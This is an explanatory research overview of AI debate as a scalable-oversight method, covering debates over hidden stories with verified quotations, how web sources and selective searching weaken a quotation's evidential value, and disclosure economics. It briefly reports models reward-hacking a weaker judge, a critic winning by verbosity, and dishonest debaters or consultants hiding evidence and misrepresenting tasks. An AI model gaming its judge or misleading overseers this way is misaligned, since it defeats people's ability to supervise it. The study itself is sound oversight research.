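# AI debate when the evidence comes from the open web, conflicting sources or forecasts

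## How debate works and why one trusted text favours the true side

AI debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems, usually copies of one model, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train models. A supervisor who cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true will reward both, and the model will learn to sound true. An opponent with an incentive to point out flaws might give the supervisor enough help to tell them apart. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising more knowledgeable systems scalable oversight.

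Debate rests on the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett (2025) gives the common-sense version, that the party on the right side will generally have "more and better arguments". Irving and colleagues' version is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. How far either holds depends a good deal on what evidence the debaters can show the judge. In the experiments that made debate's reputation, they could show unusually solid evidence, quotations from a single trusted text.

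### A debate about a story the judge has not read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes an example debate about why the family in a short story is travelling together. Debater A has to argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and Debater B has to argue that they want to make money. Both debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters choose to quote.

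A opens by quoting Reba, a member of the family who looks forward to building up a community: "We can have all the babies we want." B opens with Grampa, who asks his relatives "who made one hundred million dollars out of it". Neither sees the other's opening while writing. In the second round, B objects that Reba is talking about children, not a mission, and A objects that Grampa is airing a personal grievance, not describing the family's purpose. Then the judge, who never sees the story, picks an answer and states a confidence between 50% and 100%.

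One of the two answers is the ground truth, the correct answer. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match it, so a judge who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge was, so experimenters often report a Brier score as well. If the judge puts 80% on A, its penalty on that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when A is correct and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when B is correct. The Brier score is the average of these penalties over all the questions, and lower is better. A judge who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, so a judge's confidence helped overall if its score is below 0.25 and hurt if its score is above.

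Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser's answer is right half of the time, and the judge can usually question the adviser. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy for this comparison as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

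### What the experiments found

The first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write a case for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. These cases did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up from the same year, added a round of counter-arguments, and the judges did about equally well with and without the arguments.

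Michael and colleagues got the first clear success using human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, and concerned old science-fiction stories of about 6,000 words or tokens each. The judge could ask for another round or stop at any point. Accuracy was 84% after debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of the text it quoted was repeated.

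Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then made debate work with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, write sixteen candidate arguments for every turn, and had a second model without access to the story select the most persuasive one. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. Consultants got 300 words per round so that judges read about the same amount. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed well over half of the gap between judging with no help and judging with the story.

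The human judges also had better Brier scores after debate than after consultancy. When the experimenters excluded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. For practical uses of debate, this may matter more than the headline figure, since a judge who knows when to be unsure can refer the hard cases elsewhere.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues reproduced the result for debaters by training a small model to win debates, which raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

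### How the quotation check works

All of these successes depended on quotations the judge could trust. In the set-up that Khan and colleagues used, the procedure is almost comically simple:

1. The debater puts a pair of tags around any words it presents as a quotation.
2. A program normalises both the quotation and the full story, which means that it strips out the punctuation and turns every letter into lower case.
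3. The program searches the normalised story for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds an exact match, it replaces the debater's tags with tags that mean "verified". If it does not, the new tags mean "unverified".

The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. The program checks only text that debaters put in quotation tags, and the judge is supposed to give no credit to words presented as a quotation without them. If a debater tagged Reba's line "We can have all the babies we want", it would pass with a capital letter missing or a comma added, but it would fail if the debater changed "want" to "need".

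This check doesn't rely on a model's judgement, so there is nobody to persuade. But a match shows only that the words occur in the story. An authentic quotation can still mislead, because the check doesn't cover who spoke the words, whether the speaker meant them, or what came in the next line.

### Four premises

Why should this arrangement favour the true side? The argument needs four things to be so.

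1. The text settles the answer.
2. Checking a quotation costs nothing.
3. Both debaters see all of the text, so either one can answer an omission.
4. The judge can see what a quotation bears on.

Together, these four conditions put the debater with the false answer at a disadvantage. The check would flag invented evidence, so that debater can only quote selectively. The opponent has the same pages and can produce the passage that undermines the argument, and the judge will recognise that it does. If any one of the conditions fails, the false side regains a way to mislead the judge.

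Khan and colleagues made sure the text settled the answer by keeping only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and had called answerable and unambiguous. They also required that fewer than half of the readers who had only 45 seconds got it right, so the answer had to be in the story but not obvious from a quick look. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5% accuracy, which is further evidence that the text settles the answers. Debate did worse where the text settled less. Among the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

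An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows the value of letting judges easily check quotations. When debaters gave only arguments, model judges became less accurate, because a debater on the false side could lie more easily. When debaters gave only quotations, judges became much more accurate than with both, so the arguments seem to help the wrong side. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up an alternative narrative and the judge would have no way of finding out. The same worry applies to debates that cite web pages.

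The best evidence about omissions comes from wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues reviewed every consultancy that ended in one and found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74% in their study. A consultant who avoids an awkward passage looks just like one for whom no such passage exists, and questioning rarely helps. This kind of error almost disappears when there is an opponent, and mistakes by the true side take its place. The correct debater's poor choice of quotations played a part in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study and 46% in Michael and colleagues'. Judges also did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%), which is evidence against the idea that judges simply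 need more text.

Arnesen and colleagues tried a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but the two advisers never see each other's claims. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of the protection against omission may therefore come from having someone on each side with a reason to quote the text, and less than one would think from the rebuttals.

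The premise that the judge can see what a quotation bears on has the least support, mainly because the stories made this easy. They are popular fiction in plain English, and a line of dialogue needs no expert to explain it. Human judges seldom made errors of this kind. An invalid leap of logic contributed to 2% of the wrong debate verdicts, compared with 25% for inattention. Experiments with weak model judges are more informative. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which the debaters held an article that the judge could not see, with a similar quotation check. Most of the judges did better with debate than without help. The weakest, a small open model called Gemma 7B, did not, apparently because it could not use the verified passages that all the judges were given.

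### Truth's advantage, and what the judge already knew

Judge accuracy combines several factors, so the one that matters for debate as an idea, truth's advantage, has to be measured separately. Truth's advantage is how much more likely a debater is to win when assigned the true answer than when assigned the false one, with skill held equal. If *w*ₜ is the probability of winning with the true answer and *w*ₓ is the probability of winning with the false one, truth's advantage is *w*ₜ − *w*ₓ. When it is zero, being assigned the true answer doesn't help a debater win, and the debate is a contest of rhetoric.

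If every debater argues each side equally often, judge accuracy is the average of *w*ₜ and 1 − *w*ₓ, and a line of algebra gives

truth's advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1.

So when copies of the same model debated, the human judges' 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 76 percentage points, and the model judges' 76% to 52 points. By the same calculation, the model judges' 54% accuracy in consultancy gives an advantage of only 8 points, meaning that they believed the consultant almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

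Other researchers measure the same thing on other scales. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, one for its debates on the correct side and one for its debates on the incorrect side, and compared them. A gap of 100 points means that the stronger player wins about 64% of the time. The correct side had the higher rating, and its lead grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses the judge's stated probabilities instead of verdicts. If the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the "agent score difference" is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

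It is hard to hold the debaters' skill equal, because current models have gone through training that favours honesty. Khan and colleagues found that a model on the wrong side will often concede. If it conceded every time, judge accuracy would be 100%, but that result would not be evidence that debate favours the truth. They reduced the problem by pitting the correct answer against the most tempting wrong one, for which a long story usually offers some quotable support. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because the model was a bad liar. Some of any measured advantage for the true side may therefore come from the debater's training, and could shrink with a model that lies well.

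The other contaminant is what the judge believed before hearing any arguments. A judge who already knows the answer gives the true side a large advantage whatever the debaters argue. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore score a judge who hears no one, and treat the true answer's advantage there as the baseline a protocol must beat. In their small test on school mathematics problems, where the debaters had a calculator and the judge did not, debate beat the baseline and consultancy fell below it.

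The main reason for using fiction is that it keeps judges' accuracy low when they have no help. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges gave each answer a probability of 45% to 55% before the debate in 91% of cases. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues got 60% with no help, so the questions must have given a little away, but that figure comes from a separate batch of only 24 questions. Taking the numbers at face value, debate itself added 28 percentage points of accuracy for both human judges (60% to 88%) and model judges (48% to 76%).

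### When the debaters hold no private text

When no story is hidden from the judge, the gains from debate are smaller and less dependable. Khan and colleagues had already found this in their own trials. When debaters and judge were the same model with the same information, debate gave worse answers on nine of ten standard benchmarks than asking the model directly. Stronger debaters did not help a weaker judge either.

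Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on nine tasks of 128 questions each. On the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, judges did better with debate than alone, but not as well as judges who could read the article. Results were mixed on the closed tasks, which cover mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge and give everyone the same question and no article. Of two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 did better with debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called the lack of positive results on such tasks "a little bit disappointing".

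All the debaters still did better on those tasks when they argued for the correct answer, and the difference was often clearest on the closed tasks, where debate helped judges least. The most likely explanation is the judge's prior knowledge. A judge who can partly solve a mathematics problem alone will favour the right answer whoever argues for it, so the advantage would not come from the debate. Kenton and colleagues also found no clear tendency for the advantage to grow with the debaters' skill on closed tasks, so that trend, the most encouraging one from the hidden-story work, may not carry over.

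Later work has narrowed down when debate helps a judge who can see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it. In three of five pairings of models, the judge was markedly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones with the critic than under consultancy, and in the other two there was no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by trying a counterexample, instead of taking them on trust. They acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. They also note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that debate helped in the hidden-story experiments partly by finding the relevant lines. A good search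 engine might do some of that work.

Results from training are similar. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. With no critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. This modest gain closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the true answers. To get it, the experimenters had to limit how much the critic could write, because the critic had been winning almost every exchange by writing more and more.

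*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast with the hidden stories. Its debaters had no private text and argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the experimenters asked judges for their beliefs beforehand. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it unchanged. When the experimenters did not alter model judges' beliefs, those judges started at around 85%, and debate then significantly improved one judge's accuracy but lowered that of several others. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. The human judges' 57.6% is a truth's advantage of about 15 points, compared with 76 points when Khan and colleagues' human judges could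 rely on checked quotations from a story.

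## What an authentic quotation proves

When a debater quotes a short story, the judge only needs a program to confirm that the words are there. The story determines what happens in it, so a line that appears in the text and means what it seems to mean can be treated as true. A web page can be wrong about its subject, so a debater can quote a real page accurately, pass the exact-match check, and still leave the judge believing something false.

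### Five questions about a quotation

A quotation is authentic if its words appear in the named source. To conclude that a claim based on it is true, a judge has to answer five questions.

1. Do the words appear in the source?
2. Do they keep their meaning in context?
3. Do they support the claim, supposing that the source is right?
4. Is the source reliable, meaning that its statements on this matter are usually true?
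5. Is the claim true?

A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source. Judging whether the quotation is faithful to its context and supports the claim takes a reader who understands both the passage and the claim. The source's reliability depends on its track record, which the page seldom shows. A claim can be true even if the quotation fails all these tests, since an unreliable page may still give the right date. A bad quotation is therefore a reason to ignore the evidence, but it is hardly ever evidence that the claim is false.

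*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) showed early on how far these answers can diverge. The team, which included Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, trained a DeepMind language model called GopherCite to answer questions with a quotation from a page that Google Search had returned. Once the model had opened a quotation, the software let it write only strings that occurred in the page, so every quotation was verbatim. Without that constraint, and after a short round of training, the model quoted verbatim about 75% of the time. The team did not try to screen out untrustworthy pages.

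Paid raters then judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer could be one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page to that effect. The raters marked this as supported but not plausible. When asked about the day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, it gave an exact date but quoted a verse with no date in it, so the answer was plausible but not supported.

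On ordinary factual questions that people had typed into Google, 80% of GopherCite's answers were both supported and plausible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, 59.3% were supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were true. The underlying model, without quotations, had given truthful answers 31.0% of the time. Part of that drop is because GopherCite gave fewer noncommittal answers (96.9% of its answers were informative, against 82.2% for the underlying model). The two models gave similar shares of answers that were both truthful and informative (22.2% and 21.2%). On this test, checked quotations did not make the answers more truthful.

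When a user asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an accurate statement of the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them", based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, although their instructions were to withhold "supported" from any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem. *GopherCite* (2022), a shorter account for general readers, proposed letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true inside the advertisement.

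Menick and colleagues also saw a deeper problem, which applies to debate too. How well quotations support the truth depends on what people have written down. Nobody publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered a question about how much of the brain people use because people have written articles debunking the ten-percent myth.

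Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. An exact-match check would catch many of these errors, but it would not catch a citation to a page that doesn't support the statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues tested for this in medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so the rates are probably out of date.

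### Hard cases

Six kinds of web evidence show how the five answers can differ. Each case assumes that the debater faithfully copied the words on the screen.

| Case | Words there? | Meaning kept? | Supports the claim? | Reliable on this? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No longer | Open |
| Outdated figure | Yes | Only with its date | For that year | For that year | Once, perhaps not now |
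| Press release | Yes | Yes | Yes, at face value | On some matters | Open |
| Satire | Yes | No | Only if read literally | No | Usually not |
| Copied page | Yes | Usually | As well as the original | No more than the original | As likely as with the original |
| Snippet rewritten by a model | In the snippet | Perhaps | Perhaps | Depends on the page behind it | Open |

If a journal retracts a clinical paper containing the sentence "the drug halved deaths", copies of the original can remain online, and a program that searches one for the sentence will still find a match. The retraction removes the paper's value as evidence, but it doesn't show that the drug fails, because journals also retract papers over faked approvals and muddled data. A judge who learns of the retraction should return to what they believed about the claim before the arguments.

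An outdated figure can come from an excellent source. A city's population in a 2009 census report was correct in 2009, but the date usually appears at the top of the page, outside the quoted text that the program checks, and the debater doesn't have to quote it.

The reliability of a press release depends on the claim. A company is a good source for the launch date and price of its new battery, but a poor one for the claim that the battery lasts twice as long as a rival's. A list of approved websites can't capture that difference. Menick and colleagues rejected such a list for other reasons, namely that even good sources like Wikipedia contain errors and that no list would cover every claim people ask about.

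Readers recognise satire from the surrounding text, so the length of a quotation matters. One of GopherCite's answers quoted a joke page about palm reading, which said that a short heart line means "you are a heartless pig". The quotation went on to mention a neighbour's remote-control car and the ending of *Love Actually*, and the raters marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported. A debater defending the answer would have quoted only the first sentence, leaving out the later text that showed the page was a joke.

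A copied page is no stronger as evidence than the original, and it is slightly weaker if the copyist dropped a caveat. A judge may mistake the two pages for independent sources and count the same evidence twice.

The wording of a quotation can itself be in doubt, because some search tools return a model-written summary instead of text from the page. If the program that checks quotations searches the summary, it confirms only that the debater copied the model. If it searches the page, it will reject the summary's wording even when the paraphrase is accurate. The check is worth having only if it runs against the published page, and even then it settles the easiest question, whether the quoted words appear there.

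A model judge may not make up for any of this. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with evidence of varying quality. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than when it came from an anonymous post, though this did not always make their answers more accurate. They were worse at judging "coincidental" evidence, a passage that reaches the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5 used such evidence to raise its accuracy from 67% to 85.4%, but its stated confidence hardly moved (85.1% to 83.5%), even though the source was only guessing. Those guesses were right, but when Kim and colleagues supplied false statements instead, accuracy fell to 57.2%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may be more careful.

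### What free searching does to a quotation

Even if the judge understands all of this, and every page is authentic, in context, on point and fairly reliable, the debater's freedom to choose which pages to quote is still a problem.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A judge multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If those odds were even, a ratio of *L* gives the claim a probability of *L* / (*L* + 1).

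Suppose ten independent pages address a claim, and each is right with probability 0.8. A page backs the claim if it contains a statement that the claim is true. Each page therefore backs the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false.

If the judge opens one page at random and it backs the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a 50% prior rises to 80%.

Now let a debater search all ten pages and show the judge one that backs the claim. What matters now is how likely the debater was to find such a page. If the claim is true, the debater fails only when all ten pages are wrong, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost exactly 1. If the claim is false, the debater fails only when all ten pages are right, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.893. The ratio is

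(1 − 0.2¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1.12,

and an even prior becomes 53%. The judge may be looking at the very same sentence on the very same page. It was worth 30 percentage points as a random find, and now it is worth three.

The debater can give stronger evidence by showing more pages. If the rules require five, the probability that at least five of the ten pages support the claim is 0.994 when the claim is true and 0.033 when it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 30. The table gives the other cases.

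| What the judge sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability from an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| One backing page, picked at random | 4 | 80% |
| One backing page, picked by a debater | 1.12 | 53% |
| Two, picked by a debater | 1.6 | 62% |
| Three, picked by a debater | 3.1 | 76% |
| Four, picked by a debater | 8.3 | 89% |
| Five, picked by a debater | 30 | 97% |
| Five pages picked at random, all of them backing | 1,024 | 99.9% |
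| Any number of backing pages, if all ten copy one origin | 4 | 80% |

A debater needs four pages to give stronger evidence than one page that the judge opened at random. The ratio of 30, which makes the claim 97% likely, holds if the debater stops at five quotations because the rules allow only five. If there is no limit and the debater has shown every page that backs the claim, the other five pages go against it. The evidence then cancels out to a ratio of exactly 1, which makes the claim 50% likely.

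The size of the pool matters just as much. The debater's single quotation has a ratio of 2.7 when there are two pages to choose from, 1.5 when there are five, and 1.01 when there are twenty. With a hundred pages the ratio is indistinguishable from 1, because some page will back almost any claim. The web has far more than a hundred pages on most subjects that people argue about, and on those subjects a single quotation from a determined searcher shows only that somebody wrote the sentence.

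The lost information is now in the debater's failure to find support. If a debater searches all ten pages and can't find one that backs the claim, the odds against the claim rise by a factor of about a million. But a judge will rarely see a failed search, and may not recognise one, since a debater who has found nothing will usually talk about something else.

If all ten pages copy one origin, they are all right or all wrong. A backing page then exists only if the origin backs the claim, which happens with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the ratio is 4 again. A single quotation regains its full value because the debater had no differing pages to choose between, but ten quotations are worth no more than one. A judge who treated them as ten independent witnesses would multiply ten 4s together and be almost certain of the claim, when it still has a one in five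 chance of being false.

Most real cases fall between fully independent pages and copies of a single source. If the ten pages trace back to two sources, five to each, a debater can show five supporting pages whenever either source supports the claim. The likelihood ratio for those five pages is 2.7, but a judge who allowed for the debater's searching and not for the copying would put it at 30. Experiments are needed to find out whether judges notice repeated sources.

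### Allowing for the choice

Economists have studied the same problem in drug trials, where the person running the trial wants the drug approved. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) gives a small example. A drug's effect is either 0 or 1 in Milan and, independently, in Copenhagen, with even chances. The evaluator cares about the average of the two. A researcher knows the effect in one of the cities and can choose where to run the trial. The result is the drug's effect in the chosen city plus 0 or 1 for the patient's own health, also with even chances, so it can be 0, 1 or 2.

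In an honest trial, the best result occurs a quarter of the time and raises the expected average effect from 0.5 to 0.75. If the researcher picks the better city, the best result occurs three eighths of the time, but a rational evaluator who sees it expects an average effect of only 0.67. The worst result becomes rarer, falling from one trial in four to one in eight, and it lowers the expected effect to 0 instead of 0.25. A motivated search therefore makes favorable evidence more common but weaker, and unfavorable evidence rarer but stronger. The ten pages show the same pattern more starkly.

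Selection does not always destroy information. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018), by the same three economists, compares *n* random observations with the best *n* out of a larger number *k*. If the observations are normally distributed around the truth, the selected ones are more informative, provided the evaluator knows about the selection. The best of many normal draws is too high by a fairly predictable amount, which the evaluator can subtract. With exponentially distributed errors, where extreme values are more common, selection always makes the observations less informative.

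A debater's best evidence may help a judge a good deal when evidence varies in strength, because the best page for a false claim should then look weaker than the best page for a true one. It helps less when pages simply back a claim or don't, since the best pages for true and false claims then look alike. This gives some reason to prefer questions where quoted evidence can vary in quality, such as in the size and design of a study, to questions where anyone can write a page answering "yes".

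The correction is hard to make because it depends on *k*, the number of observations the searcher had to choose from, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about *k* tends to harm the evaluator. People may also be bad at making it. Degan, Li and Xie tested the theory in a laboratory in *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* (2019). Volunteers playing researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators did not. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory they should sometimes have lost, because a suspicious evaluator will discount even honest results.

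### What an opponent adds

Debate addresses selective quotation by letting an opponent choose evidence too, as Menick and colleagues themselves suggested. If one agent cites a study that nobody could replicate, an opponent can cite the failed replications. An opponent also helps with claims that no quotation could establish, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Such a claim gains support each time an opponent with a reason to look for a counterexample fails to find one.

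In the ten-page example, the opponent supplies the pages that the first debater left out. If both sides show everything, the judge sees all ten. A split of six pages to four gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% probability, that the side with six is right. A judge who picks the side with more pages, and tosses a coin when the numbers are equal, will be right 98% of the time.

But debates have word limits, so suppose that each side may show only one page. The side with the true answer will nearly always have one. The side with the false answer will have one 89% of the time, and the judge, seeing one page for each answer, can then only guess. Overall accuracy is 55%. A judge who hears a single adviser, and believes the adviser whenever a page appears, is also right 55% of the time, so adding an opponent doesn't improve accuracy. The true side's advantage is 11 percentage points. With two pages each,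 accuracy is 69%, with three it is 84%, with four 94% and with five 98%. Allowing more pages helps the judge only if the limit is high enough for the false side to run out.

A lone adviser who must meet the same quota gives the same accuracy at every step. A judge who knows that there are ten pages, how reliable they are and that the adviser is trying hard doesn't need an opponent, because the judge can demand five backing pages and reject the claim if they don't arrive. An opponent helps a judge who lacks this knowledge. If there are really a hundred pages, an adviser defending a false claim can produce about twenty, which will impress anybody who doesn't know about the other eighty. An opponent with enough space can produce those eighty, so the judge doesn't need to know the size of the pool.

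The opponent's help can fail in several ways, even when the judge is careful.

- The missing pages may not exist. Red Bull's wings are an example, and so is any false claim that experts consider too silly to refute.
- The opponent may not be able to reach them. They may be behind a paywall, in another language or too far down the search results for its budget.
- One side's pages may have more copies. Suppose that there are two origins that disagree, and nine pages descend from one while a single page descends from the other. Counting pages gives a ratio of 65,536 in favour of the copied side, and counting origins gives 1. An opponent can point this out, and matching strings is quite a good way to find copies.
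- The pages may share an error. If each page is right with probability 0.4, as might happen with a popular myth, a judge who sees all ten and follows the majority will be right only 27% of the time. A complete record is then worse than a coin toss.

A more general problem is that equal speaking time can make unequal evidence look balanced. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example. One fifth of the observations in a large pool have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high answer and shows only 9s, and the other wants a low answer and shows only 4s. If they show equal numbers of observations, a judge who averages them gets 6.5, even though every observation shown is true.

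Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign the opportunities to speak before anybody has seen the evidence. Each observation gets its own slot, which stays empty if the owner withholds the observation. The advocate with the 9s then fills a fifth of its slots, the advocate with the 4s fills four fifths, and the display averages 5. The equivalent in a debate over ten pages would be to deal each side five pages at random and let it show or withhold each one. On average the true side would show four and the false side one. The judge doesn't have to correct for anything, which is a major advantage if people are as bad at correcting as the laboratory results suggest. They acknowledge that somebody has to register the studies in advance, confirm that each result is authentic and make sure that reposting a result does not earn a second slot. If both sides can move their unused space to their favourite items,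 the average returns to 6.5.

Most debate experiments let debaters fill their word limit with whatever they like. This did little harm in the hidden-text experiments, since one good line from the story could defeat any number of misleading ones. It matters far more when the judge has to weigh pages against each other.

### What the economics of disclosure assumes

Economists have a formal argument that competition between interested parties brings out the truth under fairly precise conditions. It explains why debate over a single text works so well.

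*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) is the classic treatment. In its model, the interested parties can provide verifiable information, so they may hide things but can't lie. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties know about and what they want may not need competition between them, because a party's silence suggests that the facts are unfavourable to it. If the decision maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough to make up for it, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has reason to reveal what the other would hide. The judge who knows there are ten pages is in much the same position as the informed decision maker, and the judge who doesn't is in much the same position as the uninformed one.

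According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the hopeful result depends on some party wanting the truth to be known in every possible state of the world. Debate meets this condition by assigning the true answer to one debater, provided that the true answer is one of the two on offer and that the debater does its best.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) contains a short proof that shows the argument's other assumptions. A judge must choose between two actions, and which is better depends on whether some quantity is positive or negative. One party prefers the first action whenever the quantity is positive, and its rival prefers the second whenever it is negative. Disclosure costs nothing. A party may reveal the exact value, reveal a range that contains it or stay silent, but it cannot produce evidence that rules out the true value. If the quantity is positive and the judge is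 about to choose wrongly, the first party can reveal the exact value and force the right choice. Its rival can do the same when the quantity is negative. So no outcome in which the judge chooses wrongly can last, and adding an opposed second party never leaves the judge worse off.

The proof requires that the debater with the true answer can show something that ends the argument. A story comes close to providing this, because the debater can quote the decisive line. A web page has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 1.12 if somebody went looking for it, and the other side can respond with a page of its own. The programs can verify that somebody wrote the quoted words, but that doesn't rule out the false answer.

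If nothing checks what debaters say, competition between them does not guarantee a better verdict. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, treat each message as evidence for a judge who multiplies the messages' likelihood ratios together. They show that when debaters can send any message without penalty and care only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. Competition may still help, and they accept the results of Khan and colleagues as cases where it did. In their own tests on finding errors in AI answers, the competing debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and the verdicts were much worse than a single model's.

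An exact-match check rules out invented quotations, which should move debate far from that empty equilibrium, but letting debaters search freely undoes much of the gain. If a debater can find an authentic quotation for either answer, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it would be for an invented quotation. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the debaters' messages are independent evidence, which is false when two quotations trace back to the same press release.

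Most models with several parties, including Milgrom and Roberts's, give all the informed parties identical information, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out. That assumption fails on the open web, where two debaters who search separately have different pages. The paper also allows for parties who know nothing, which undermines the inference from silence. A judge can take silence as a sign that a debater is hiding something only if the debater must have had something to show. If a debater shows no page on some point, the page may not exist, it may be damaging, or the search engine may have ranked it too low for the debater to find. Debaters who had read the same story could not plead ignorance.

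Each quotation also uses up part of a debater's word limit. When disclosure uses up resources in this way, each party reveals less if it expects the other to reveal more, as Cao and Sun summarise the result. Debaters with tight limits might therefore leave a shared weakness unexplored.

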